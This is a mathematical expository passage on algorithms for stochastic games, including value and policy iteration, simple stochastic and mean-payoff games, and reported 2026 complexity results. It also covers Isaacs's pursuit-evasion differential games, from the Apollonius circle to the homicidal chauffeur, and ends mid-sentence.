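Shapley's existence proof also gives an algorithm for discounted games. If we apply his operation $T$ repeatedly, the lists converge to the values of the states. How quickly they converge, and whether a faster method exists, depends on the discount factor and on whether the players move in turns or at the same time. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for games with turns was an open question for more than thirty years, until the autumn of 2026.

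### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from any list $v_0$, usually all zeros, and computes $v_{n+1} = Tv_n$. Each round solves one matrix game per state. Since $T$ shrinks distances by the factor $\gamma$,

$$\lVert v_n - v^* \rVert \le \gamma^n \lVert v_0 - v^* \rVert ,$$

and if $v_0 = 0$ and no stage payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the right-hand side is at most $\gamma^n M/(1-\gamma)$. For deciding when to stop, a bound that uses only computed numbers is more convenient. The distance from $v$ to $v^*$ is at most the distance from $v$ to $Tv$ plus the distance from $Tv$ to $v^*$, and the latter is at most $\gamma \lVert v - v^* \rVert$. Hence

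$$\lVert v - v^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert v - Tv \rVert}{1-\gamma}.$$

If a round changes no entry by more than $\delta$, the list it started from is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true values. A maximiser who plays the optimal mixtures for a list that is off by at most $\varepsilon$ guarantees a payoff within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the values lowers the guaranteed payoff by at most 0.18.

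Take a game with a single active state, whose payoff matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The discount factor is 1/2, and play continues only if both players choose their second option. The Shapley equation is

$$v = \operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 + v/2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{2+v}{4+v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v^2 + 3v - 2 = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v = \frac{\sqrt{17}-3}{2} \approx 0.5616 .$$

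Starting from 0, value iteration gives 1/2, 5/9 ≈ 0.5556, 23/41 ≈ 0.5610 and 105/187 ≈ 0.5615. The bound guarantees only that the error at least halves at each step, but here it falls about tenfold. This is because each player chooses the second option with probability 0.44, so play continues with probability 0.19, and future payoffs are then discounted by half.

Other games attain the bound. If a state has a payoff of 1 and always returns to itself, the error shrinks by exactly $\gamma$ in each round. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 459 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about $5 \times 10^{15}$ rounds at $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-50}$, even though this $\gamma$ can be written with only 50 binary digits. The number of rounds can therefore be exponential in the length of the input, as Soleymani and Farina (2026) point out in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*.

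### Why one linear programme is not enough

Here, as in the snowball game, the data are rational but the value is irrational. A linear programme built from the data by ordinary arithmetic cannot have an irrational value, because the corners of its feasible region solve linear equations with rational coefficients and are therefore rational.

The obstacle is a product of unknowns. With only one player, a maximiser, the values solve a linear programme: minimise $\sum_s v(s)$ subject to $v(s) \ge g(s,i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,i)\, v(s')$ for every state and action. With two players, the maximiser's guarantee in state $s$ reads

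$$\sum_i x_i \Big[ g(s,i,j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,i,j)\, v(s') \Big] \ge v(s) \quad \text{for every } j,$$

where the unknown probability $x_i$ multiplies the unknown value $v(s')$. In 1981 Thiruvenkatachari Parthasarathy and Raghavan found that the difficulty disappears when one player alone controls the transitions. The value is then rational, and one linear programme finds it.

Irrational values also make exact questions harder than approximate ones. A chance move might lead into one of many one-state games like the one above, each with its own square root. Whether the overall value exceeds a given threshold then depends on whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number. Michael Garey, Ronald Graham and David Johnson pointed out in 1976 that this comparison is difficult because the two sides may agree to a great many digits. Exact methods are practical when there are few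 states. For example, the determinant formula of Attia and Oliu-Barton allows bisection, because the value of the auxiliary matrix game is positive if the trial number $z$ is too low and negative if $z$ is too high.

### Policy iteration, and how it can cycle

Value iteration finds a strategy in every round but uses it for only one stage, whereas policy iteration computes the strategy's payoff over the whole game. In the method that Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published in 1966, adapted to discounted games, each round begins by solving the matrix games for the current list $v_k$ and keeping the maximiser's optimal mixture in every state. The algorithm then computes the minimiser's best response to this stationary strategy, a one-player problem over all the states, and takes the resulting payoffs as $v_{k+1}$.

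The method converges because the list never decreases. Suppose that $v_k \le Tv_k$, which holds if some stationary strategy of the maximiser guarantees $v_k$. Against the maximiser's new strategy, one stage followed by payments according to $v_k$ is worth at least $Tv_k$. Playing the strategy for more stages guarantees at least as much, so $v_{k+1} \ge Tv_k$. The maximiser can also secure $v_{k+1}$, so $v_{k+1} \le v^*$. Each round therefore reduces the error at least as much as a round of value iteration, and often much more.

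Computing the best response is the slowest step. In 1969 Moshe Pollatschek and Benjamin Avi-Itzhak proposed skipping it. Their algorithm fixes both players' optimal mixed strategies in the current matrix games and solves a system of linear equations for the payoff those strategies produce. They proved that it converges when the players' actions have little influence on the next state. Jan van der Wal showed in 1978 that it can cycle without that condition.

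His counterexample has one active state, discount factor 3/4 and a payoff matrix with rows (3, 6) and (2, 1). Play always continues, except that after the maximiser's first row and the minimiser's second column it continues only with probability 1/3. For a current estimate $v$ the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 + \tfrac34 v & 6 + \tfrac14 v \\ 2 + \tfrac34 v & 1 + \tfrac34 v \end{pmatrix}.$$

When $v$ is below 6, the saddle point is the top left entry, and playing that pair of actions forever is worth $3/(1-\tfrac34) = 12$. When $v$ is above 10, the saddle point is the bottom right entry, and playing that pair forever is worth $1/(1-\tfrac34) = 4$. So the algorithm goes from 0 to 12, then to 4, then back to 12. The true saddle point is the top right entry, which is the matrix's saddle point only when $v$ is between 6 and 10. Its value solves $v = 6 + v/4$, which gives 8.

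| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 0 | 3 | 5.25 | 6.94 | 7.73 | 7.93 |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 0 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Hoffman and Karp's method succeeds at once because the minimiser's best response to the first row is the second column. The other method is Newton's method for the equation $v - Tv = 0$. It replaces $T$ with its tangent line at the current point and solves the resulting linear equation for the next $v$. In a one-player problem $T$ bends only one way, so Newton's method cannot overshoot after the first step. With two players, maximising bends $T$ upwards and minimising bends it downwards, so the steps can overshoot on both sides.

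Jerzy Filar and Bolesław Tolwinski proposed in 1991 to shorten a step until it reduces the gap between $v$ and $Tv$. In the example the gap is 2 at both 12 and 4, so the full step from 12 to 4 is rejected, and half of it gives exactly 8. Another fix is to run value iteration for a few rounds before choosing the pair of strategies. Three rounds from 0 give 6.94, where the matrix already has the right saddle point. Van der Wal himself proposed a compromise with Hoffman and Karp's method, in which the minimiser optimises against the maximiser's fixed strategy for a limited number of stages.

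### Games in which the players take turns

If only one player acts in each state, each matrix has a single row or a single column, so neither player needs to randomise. The values then solve linear equations and are rational. The difficulty is finding the right equations, because $n$ states with two actions each allow $2^n$ combinations of choices.

Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, from 1992, isolate this difficulty. A token moves on a graph whose vertices belong to the maximiser, the minimiser or chance. At a player's vertex, that player picks the next vertex, and at a chance vertex a fair coin picks between two. The maximiser wants the token to reach a target, and the value is the probability that it does when both players play optimally.

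Condon's question is whether this probability exceeds 1/2. It lies in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a stationary strategy for the maximiser. Once that strategy is fixed, the minimiser faces a one-player problem that a linear programme can solve. A strategy for the minimiser proves a "no" answer in the same way, so the question also lies in coNP. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, but for decades nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for this one.

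With a fixed discount factor the problem is easier. Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved that Hoffman and Karp's method, applied to a turn-based game with $n$ states and $m$ actions, ends after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{m}{1-\gamma} \log \frac{n}{1-\gamma}.$$

At least one action permanently leaves the strategy in every batch of about $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$ rounds, so there are at most $m$ batches. For fixed $\gamma$ this bound is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is at most polynomial in the size of the game, however many digits its payoffs and probabilities have. The bound does not extend to undiscounted games, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed games on which a standard form of policy iteration needs exponentially many rounds.

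Randomised algorithms avoid exponential running time without needing a discount. They delete a random action that the current strategy does not use and solve the smaller game recursively. If restoring the action offers no improvement, the solution is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm switches to that action and starts again. The new strategy beats every strategy that does not use the deleted action, and every strategy that omits any action whose deletion would have lowered the optimal value more. Every later strategy must therefore use all these actions, and on average a random choice fixes many of them at once.

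Halman, in *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games*, showed that these games fit an abstract framework for linear programming, so that an algorithm by Micha Sharir and Emo Welzl applies to them. In July 2026 a sharper analysis of Random-Action-Removal, a simple algorithm of this family, established an expected running time of

$$e^{O(\sqrt{n \ln (m/n)})},$$

which improves slightly on a much more complicated algorithm by Hansen and Zwick from 2015. For 100 states with two actions each, the exponent is about 8.3 if the hidden constant is 1, which makes about 4,000 steps, against $2^{100}$ combinations of choices.

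Since 2025 there has also been a polynomial-time reduction from these games to semidefinite programming, which optimises over symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. It replaces each value $x$ with $X = b^x$, where the base $b$ is huge. The condition at a chance vertex, $x_0 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2$, becomes $X_0^2 \le X_1 X_2$, which holds exactly when the matrix with rows $(X_1, X_0)$ and $(X_0, X_2)$ has no negative eigenvalue. The condition at a maximiser's vertex, $x_0 \le \max(x_1, x_2)$, becomes $X_0 \le X_1 + X_2$, and the base is so large that using a sum instead of a maximum hardly matters. The numbers $X$ can have exponentially many digits, so the reduction did not by itself yield a polynomial-time algorithm.

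### Mean-payoff and parity games

In a mean-payoff game, every edge of the graph has a number, and the payoff is the long-run average of the numbers along the path. Zwick and Paterson (1996) credit Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski with proving that every such game without chance vertices has a value, and that both players can achieve it by always choosing the same edge at each of their vertices. The path then ends up repeating a simple cycle, so the value is the average of the numbers on that cycle, a fraction whose denominator is at most the number of vertices $n$.

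Zwick and Paterson turned this into an algorithm. Suppose the edge numbers are integers of size at most $W$. The best total over $k$ moves, divided by $k$, differs from the value by at most $2nW/k$. The value is a fraction with denominator at most $n$, and two different fractions of this kind differ by at least $1/(n(n-1))$. So after $4n^3W$ rounds of undiscounted value iteration, only one such fraction is close enough to be the value. The running time is polynomial in $W$, but not in the number of binary digits needed to write $W$, which is only 30 when $W$ is a billion.

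In a parity game each vertex has a whole-number priority, and the winner depends on whether the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. These games arise when engineers verify that a program always behaves as specified. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, mean-payoff games to discounted games, and discounted games to simple stochastic games, so each kind is no harder than the next, up to polynomial factors. Daniel Andersson and Miltersen proved that with chance vertices, the turn-based versions of all of them are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

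In 2017 Cristian Calude and colleagues solved parity games in quasipolynomial time, meaning time $2^{(\log L)^c}$ for inputs of length $L$ and some constant $c$. This eventually grows more slowly than $2^{\sqrt{L}}$ but faster than any polynomial. Later work indicated that their techniques do not extend to mean-payoff games.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), they solve 372 major open problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an online catalogue of part of the release, groups several manuscripts under quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. One, dated 25 September, covers mean-payoff games without chance, and a companion gives a randomised algorithm for the same games. Another covers mean-payoff parity games, which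 combine mean-payoff and parity objectives.

The most general manuscript, of 5 October, covers turn-based mean-payoff games with chance vertices. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, state its result exactly. If the payoffs are integers and the probabilities rational, the algorithm finds every vertex whose value is at least zero, without randomisation, in

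$$2^{O((\log (L+2))^2)}$$

operations on single bits, where $L$ is the length of the whole input. Subtracting a constant from every payoff lowers every value by that constant, so the same algorithm can test any other threshold, and a bisection then finds the values.

Finding good strategies is a separate task from computing values. In a discounted game, once the values are known, any action that attains the maximum or minimum in the Shapley equation is optimal. In a mean-payoff game, several edges may lead to vertices of equal value, but a player who keeps choosing the wrong ones can postpone the profitable move forever and never achieve that value. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that knowing the values does not make finding optimal strategies substantially easier.

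Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that by 9 October OpenAI had published proofs in the proof checker Lean for about 42% of the papers and had withdrawn three, all in algebraic geometry, because of a misplaced minus sign. Soleymani and Farina independently reached OpenAI's quasipolynomial bound for stochastic games in the same month as OpenAI, by a more general method.

The list $v^*$ of a discounted game's values is the unique fixed point of $T$. Suppose a trial list $v$ is furthest from $v^*$ in state $s$, where it is off by $R$. Applying $T$ brings every state to within $\gamma R$ of its true value, so in state $s$ the change from $v$ to $Tv$ must be toward the true value. In other states the change may be away from the true value. An algorithm faster than value iteration has to use these directions without knowing which state's direction is reliable.

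Soleymani and Farina keep a cube that contains $v^*$ and shrink it. For each state they push one of two opposite faces inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. Either choice is safe unless $v^*$ lies within an eighth of one of the faces. Solving two problems with half as many states gives advice that is reliable only when $v^*$ is extremely close to a face. A weighted vote over many such pieces of advice, a technique called boosting, widens the margin to an eighth. With $d$ states, an answer accurate to $\varepsilon$ takes at most

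$$\Big(\log \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(\log^2 d)}$$

arithmetic operations and applications of $T$. For comparison, the method of Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis (2024) needed only polynomially many applications of such a map but exponential time to decide where to apply it. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm does not require the players to take turns, so it also approximates the values of Shapley's simultaneous-move games in quasipolynomial time.

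### What the linear-programming algorithm adds

The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming followed on 24 November. Huiberts explains that until then, the known guarantees for linear programmes were only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations, and not just the time each one took, could grow with the number of digits in the data. Strongly polynomial algorithms existed for special classes. According to *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026), Nimrod Megiddo introduced the notion of strongly polynomial algorithms along with one for systems with two variables per inequality, and Éva Tardos then found one for minimum-cost circulation problems.

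The new bound applies to matrix games, which helps value iteration. The matrix entries gain digits each round, as the fractions 5/9, 23/41 and 105/187 did, but the bound on the steps in each round no longer grows with the number of digits. A one-player problem is a single linear programme, so the full best response in Hoffman and Karp's method now has a strongly polynomial bound for every discount factor. The values of simultaneous-move games can still be irrational, and none of this gives them exactly.

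Lu and colleagues adapted a search procedure from OpenAI's linear-programming paper to solve mean-payoff games. They begin with discounted games without chance vertices. Their algorithm keeps one strategy for each player and computes the payoff each strategy guarantees, so the game's value lies between these two payoffs. A fixed-point search around the midpoint then finds better actions, and the gap at least halves in every round.

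Halving alone could take a number of rounds that depends on the digits of the payoffs. Without chance, any pair of strategies leads along a path into a cycle, so each strategy's payoff is a sum of at most $n$ numbers from a fixed list, and every possible gap is a combination of at most $2n$ numbers from that list. Lu and colleagues prove that the magnitudes of such combinations fall into a limited number of bands, each narrow enough to cross in polynomially many halvings. The gap must therefore be exactly zero after polynomially many rounds.

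They then choose a discount factor so close to 1 that raising it further does not change the optimal strategies, which are therefore also optimal for the mean payoff. This gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance. To handle chance vertices, they replace one with an exit whose payment is unknown, then run the solver for the smaller game with that payment as a variable. Each comparison the solver makes can require another full run, so each additional chance vertex roughly squares the running time. The bound for a graph of size $N$ with $k$ chance vertices is $N^{O(2^k)}$, which is polynomial only for fixed $k$.

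The number of chance vertices no longer matters if the number of steps may depend on the digits. Lu and colleagues also prove that the adapted search approximates a fixed point of any map that never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists. It does so in time polynomial in the number of entries and the digits of accuracy. In October, Soleymani and Farina had called whether such an algorithm exists a central open problem and set out the consequences. Such an algorithm solves simple stochastic games in polynomial time and, through known reductions, stochastic parity and mean-payoff games. It also approximates the values of simultaneous-move discounted games in polynomial time. Kalai's list of the November results includes a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

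These algorithms settle the theoretical question but are not yet useful in practice. Lu and colleagues bound the number of trials in the search they adapt by something of order $d^{60}$ for $d$ unknowns, and $2^{60}$ is already more than $10^{18}$. Policy iteration remains the practical method. The examples that make it take exponential time depend on very precisely chosen payoffs, and they stop working when those payoffs are changed slightly at random. Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra proved in 2024 that policy iteration takes polynomial time on average after such changes for one class of deterministic games. They extended the analysis to deterministic games on any graph in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026). Ali Asadi, Krishnendu Chatterjee and a colleague independently reached similar guarantees in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic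 Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026).

### Learning the game by playing it

All these methods need the payoffs and transition probabilities. When they are unknown, a player can estimate values from experience. Michael Littman's minimax-Q, introduced in 1994, keeps a number $Q(s,i,j)$ for every state and pair of actions, an estimate of the payoff if the players choose $i$ and $j$ now and play optimally afterwards. After observing a payoff $g$ and a next state $s'$, the algorithm updates

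$$Q(s,i,j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,i,j) + \alpha \big[\, g + \gamma \operatorname{val} Q(s', \cdot, \cdot) \,\big],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and val is the value of the matrix game formed by the entries for $s'$. In effect this is value iteration on one entry at a time, with $\alpha$ averaging out the randomness. In the one-state game at the start of this section nothing is random, so $\alpha = 1$ works. Once the other three entries are correct, repeated visits to the lower right entry reproduce the values 0.5, 0.5556 and 0.5610. In general the estimates converge if the players try every combination infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

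Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified soccer game played on a grid of four rows and five columns. He compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment and learns a deterministic strategy. Both methods beat a random player in more than 99% of games. He then trained a challenger against each learned strategy. The minimax-Q strategies won more than a third of these games, and the Q-learning strategies won none, because an opponent can always block an attacker whose moves are predictable.

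The number of observations that learning requires depends on how the learner obtains them. The simplest case is a simulator that returns a random payoff and next state for any chosen state and pair of actions. With $S$ states and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, the table of pairs has $SAB$ entries, and estimating each of them separately takes at least that many samples. In 2022 Gen Li, Yuejie Chi, Yuting Wei and Yuxin Chen showed that this is unnecessary. In a game of $H$ stages with payoffs between 0 and 1 per stage, they find an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium from about

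$$\frac{H^4 S (A+B)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better by more than such factors. With 100 actions for each player, $A+B$ is 200, while $AB$ is 10,000. The saving comes from algorithms based on regret, in which each player keeps track only of their own actions.

Without a simulator, the learner can reach a state only by playing the game to that point. V-learning, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs about $H^5 S \max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ complete plays of the game, a factor of about $H^2$ above the lower bound known at the time. This guarantee assumes that the learner controls both sides during training. If an outside opponent never chooses some actions, the learner gets no data about what those actions do.

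## Pursuit and evasion in continuous time

We can apply Shapley's equation to a chase by cutting it into stages of a hundredth of a second, with the length of each stage as its payoff. As the stages shrink towards zero, the equation turns into a differential equation and the chase becomes a differential game. Rufus Isaacs worked out this theory at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that did much of its work for the US military. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) traces the basic ideas to an internal paper of November 1951. Isaacs summarised them in four memoranda in 1954 and 1955, which became the opening chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965).

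### The equation for the value

The state $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the positions and headings of two vehicles. At every instant the pursuer chooses a control $u$ and the evader a control $w$, each from a fixed set, and the state changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, w).$$

This is the state equation. Play ends when the state enters a capture set, for example when the players come within a certain distance of each other, and the payoff is the time until capture. Let $V(x)$ be the capture time from state $x$ when both play optimally.

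Suppose that both players hold their controls fixed for a short time $h$. The state moves to approximately $x + h f(x,u,w)$, and the time $h$ has passed, so

$$V(x) \approx \min_u \max_w \big[\, h + V\big(x + h f(x,u,w)\big) \big].$$

Where $V$ is smooth, the last term is approximately $V(x) + h\, \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w)$, where the gradient $\nabla V$ lists the rates at which $V$ changes with each coordinate. Subtracting $V(x)$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ go to 0 gives

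$$1 + \min_u \max_w \, \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w) = 0, \qquad V = 0 \text{ on the capture set.}$$

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which Isaacs called the "main equation". It means that when both players play optimally, the remaining time falls by one second per second. The controls that attain the minimum and maximum depend only on the current state, as in Shapley's games. If the game ends at a fixed time and only the final position counts, $V$ also depends on the time $t$, and $\partial V/\partial t$ replaces the 1.

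### Simple pursuit and the Apollonius circle

In simple pursuit, two points move in an open plane and can change direction instantly. The pursuer's top speed is 2, the evader's is 1, and capture means that they meet. With positions $P$ and $E$, the state equation is $\dot P = u$ and $\dot E = w$. A natural guess for the value is the distance divided by the difference in speeds:

$$V = \frac{|E - P|}{2 - 1}.$$

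To check it, let $n$ be the unit vector pointing from the pursuer to the evader. Moving $E$ along $n$ lengthens the distance and moving $P$ along $n$ shortens it, so $\nabla V \cdot f = (n \cdot w - n \cdot u)/(2-1)$. The pursuer minimizes this with $u = 2n$ and the evader maximizes it with $w = n$, so both run at full speed along the line that joins them. This gives $\nabla V \cdot f = 1 - 2 = -1$, so the equation holds. From a distance of 3, capture takes time 3. The same value follows directly, because a pursuer who always runs toward the evader at full speed closes the gap at a rate of at least 1, and an evader who always runs directly away at full speed keeps that rate from exceeding 1.

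Now put the pursuer at $(0,0)$ and the evader at $(3,0)$. The points that both can reach at the same moment are twice as far from the pursuer as from the evader, so

$$x^2 + y^2 = 4\big[(x-3)^2 + y^2\big], \qquad \text{or} \qquad (x-4)^2 + y^2 = 4 .$$

This is the Apollonius circle, with radius 2 and its centre 4 units from the pursuer. The evader can reach every point inside it first, and the pursuer can reach every point outside it first.

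Suppose that both players run straight towards the same point $U$ on the circle. Each has always covered the same fraction of the way, so the new picture is the old one shrunk towards $U$. *On Vehicle Placement to Intercept Moving Targets* (2010) states that the line from pursuer to evader therefore stays parallel to its original direction, and that the new Apollonius circle lies inside the old one and touches it at $U$. For example, an evader who runs at right angles to the line between the players meets the pursuer at $(3, \sqrt 3)$ after time 1.73. If the evader turns, the pursuer can aim at the point where the new heading meets the current circle. Each new circle then still lies inside the previous one, so the evader cannot leave the original circle by turning.

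This rule requires the pursuer to know the evader's heading at every moment. *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021) gives a strategy that uses only the players' positions and forces capture as close to the original circle as the pursuer likes.

The circle also solves Isaacs's target-guarding problem, in which the evader wants to reach a target and the pursuer defends it. Suppose the target is a coast along the line $y = 3$ and the players start in the same positions as before. The payoff is the evader's distance from the coast at capture, which the evader now wants to minimise. The point of the circle nearest the coast is $(4, 2)$, at distance 1. Both players should run straight to it, and they arrive together after time $\sqrt 5$. The pursuer can stop the evader from getting any closer to the coast because the evader cannot leave the circle. The evader can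 get this close because every point on the way lies inside the circle, where the evader arrives first. If the coast ran along $y = 1.5$, it would cut the circle and the evader could land safely. In Isaacs's own version the players are equally fast, and the circle becomes the perpendicular bisector of the line between them.

*Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set* (2021) applies the circle to any convex target. If the target is not convex, two points of the circle may be equally close to it, and a guard who guesses wrongly between them may lose the target. With the pursuit strategy that forces capture near the circle, the guard does not have to guess.

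### When the order of choice matters

In the equation above the evader's maximum stands inside the pursuer's minimum, as if the evader chose $w$ after seeing $u$. Reversing the order could give a smaller number. Isaacs's condition rules this out. It requires that, for every state $x$ and every vector $p$,

$$\min_u \max_w \; p \cdot f(x,u,w) = \max_w \min_u \; p \cdot f(x,u,w).$$

The condition holds whenever $f$ is the sum of a part that depends on $u$ and a part that depends on $w$, because each player then has a separate problem. This covers simple pursuit, most games between vehicles, and linear systems with a hostile disturbance.

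Isaacs' condition fails for the state equation $\dot x = (u-w)^2$, where the minimiser chooses $u$ and the maximiser chooses $w$, both between −1 and 1. Suppose $x$ starts at 0, the game lasts one unit of time, and the payoff is the final $x$. A maximiser who reacts to $u$ can choose whichever of −1 and 1 is farther from it. The speed is then $(1 + |u|)^2$, so the minimiser does best with $u = 0$, which gives a payoff of 1. A minimiser who reacts to $w$ can copy it, so $x$ never moves. The upper value is therefore 1 and the lower value is 0.

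Randomising closes the gap, as in a matrix game. If the maximiser repeatedly tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1, and the minimiser must choose before seeing the result, the average speed is $1 + u^2$, which is at least 1. The minimiser can hold it to 1 by choosing $u = 0$, so the value is 1.

To define the two values exactly, we must specify what a strategy is when a player can react without delay. A strategy is usually defined as a rule that maps the opponent's whole course of play to one's own. If two courses of play by the opponent agree up to time $t$, the responses to them must also agree up to time $t$, so a player can react immediately but cannot anticipate. The lower value is the lowest payoff the minimiser can guarantee with such a rule, and the upper value is the highest payoff the maximiser can guarantee with one.

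### Value functions with kinks

The derivation of the equation assumed that $V$ is smooth, but in most games it is not. The difficulty arises even in a one-player problem, where a person at a point $x$ in a corridor with doors at −1 and 1 wants to leave as soon as possible at speed 1. The time needed is $V = 1 - |x|$, which has a kink in the middle, where both doors are equally near. The equation reduces to $|V'| = 1$, with $V = 0$ at the doors. It holds for $1 - |x|$ everywhere except at the kink, but it also holds, except at three kinks, for a zigzag that rises from 0 at one door to 1/2, falls to 0 in the middle, rises to 1/2 again and falls to 0 at the other door. The zigzag gives an exit time of 0 from the middle, where the correct time is 1.

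Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions in 1983 to pick out the right function. They test $V$ with smooth functions that touch it at a single point. Let $H(x,p) = \min_u \max_w p \cdot f(x,u,w)$. If a smooth function $\varphi$ touches $V$ at $x$ and lies above it nearby, replacing $V$ with $\varphi$ in the short-step formula can only raise the right-hand side, so $1 + H(x, \nabla\varphi) \ge 0$. If $\varphi$ touches from below, the inequality is reversed. A viscosity solution is a continuous function that passes every such test. In the corridor, $H(x,p) = -|p|$. The zigzag fails because a horizontal line touches it from below in the middle, and a slope of 0 would give $1 \le 0$. The true $V$ has a peak there. No smooth function can touch the peak from below, and those that touch it from above have slopes between −1 and 1, which satisfy the first inequality.

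Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1984 that, for games of fixed length with continuous data, the upper and lower values are each the unique viscosity solution of their own equation. The two equations differ only in the order of the minimum and maximum. If Isaacs's condition holds, the equations are the same, so the upper and lower values are equal and the game has a value. The viscosity theory also justifies approximating the game by shorter and shorter stages, which is how computers solve games that have no formula for their solution. Laraki and Sorin instead treat a long staged game as an approximation to a continuous game played between time 0 and time 1.

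### The homicidal chauffeur

In Isaacs's best-known game, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, whereas the pedestrian can change direction instantly. According to *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020), the story stood in for military problems and made them easier to publish.

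Take the car's speed and turning radius as units. The pedestrian's speed is $\mu < 1$, and the driver wins by coming within a distance $\ell$, the capture radius. The state seems to need five numbers, two for each position and one for the car's heading. Two are enough if we measure the pedestrian's position from the car, with $y$ pointing ahead and $x$ to the right. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, write the state equation as

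$$\dot x = -y u + \mu \sin \psi, \qquad \dot y = x u - 1 + \mu \cos \psi,$$

where $u$ is the car's rate of turn, from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and $\psi$ is the pedestrian's direction relative to the car's. The driver's control $u$ multiplies $xV_y - yV_x$, where $V_x$ and $V_y$ are the components of the gradient, so the best choice is hard left or hard right unless this quantity is zero. The pedestrian runs in the direction in which $V$ grows fastest. Putting both choices into the equation gives

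$$1 - V_y - |\,yV_x - xV_y| + \mu \sqrt{V_x^2 + V_y^2} = 0 .$$

Isaacs solved such equations backwards from the moment of capture. If the pedestrian is at an angle $\theta$ from the car's heading when they are a distance $\ell$ apart, the car approaches at speed $\cos\theta$ and the pedestrian can retreat at speed $\mu$. Capture can therefore happen only where $\cos\theta > \mu$, which for $\mu = 1/2$ means within 60 degrees of straight ahead. Isaacs traced the optimal paths backwards in time from each of these end points until they filled the plane.

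If the pedestrian starts well ahead of the car, the driver's optimal strategy is to turn as sharply as possible until the car points at the pedestrian's starting position, then drive straight. The pedestrian's is to run along that same line throughout. With $\mu = 1/2$, $\ell = 0.2$ and the pedestrian at $(5, 1)$, the car makes a quarter turn in time 1.57. The pedestrian is then 4.79 ahead, and closing the gap to 0.2 takes another 9.17, for a total of about 10.7. A car that could turn on the spot would need 9.8.

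A pedestrian close to the car can use its clumsiness. Keep $\mu = 1/2$ and $\ell = 0.2$, and put the pedestrian half a turning radius ahead of the car and a small distance $s$ to the right of its line. The pedestrian runs to the right, at a right angle to the car's heading, and the driver turns hard right. After time $t$ the pedestrian has moved $t/2$ sideways and the car $1 - \cos t$. The pedestrian gains on the car until its sideways speed, $\sin t$, reaches 1/2. This happens at $t = \pi/6$, which is also when the car draws level. The gain is then

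$$\frac{\pi}{12} - \Big(1 - \frac{\sqrt 3}{2}\Big) \approx 0.128 ,$$

and the closest approach is $s + 0.128$. If $s$ is below 0.072, the driver succeeds almost at once. If $s$ is slightly larger, the car misses and has to come round for another attempt.

The capture time therefore jumps at $s = 0.072$. The positions where it jumps form a curve on each side of the car, which Isaacs called the barrier. Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, derives its equation from the main equation. As the slope of $V$ becomes infinite, the 1 becomes negligible, which leaves

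$$\min_u \max_\psi \; n \cdot f = 0 ,$$

where $n$ is the direction at right angles to the curve. Neither player can force a crossing against correct play. The driver can stop the pedestrian from crossing to the side with the longer capture time, and the pedestrian can stop the driver from forcing a crossing the other way.

If the capture radius is below 0.128, the same dodge saves even a pedestrian who is directly in front of the car. The two barriers then meet ahead of the car and enclose the only positions from which the driver can force capture. Anywhere else, the pedestrian can survive for ever. For a general speed $\mu$ the best gain is at $\sin t = \mu$, which gives Merz's condition for escape:

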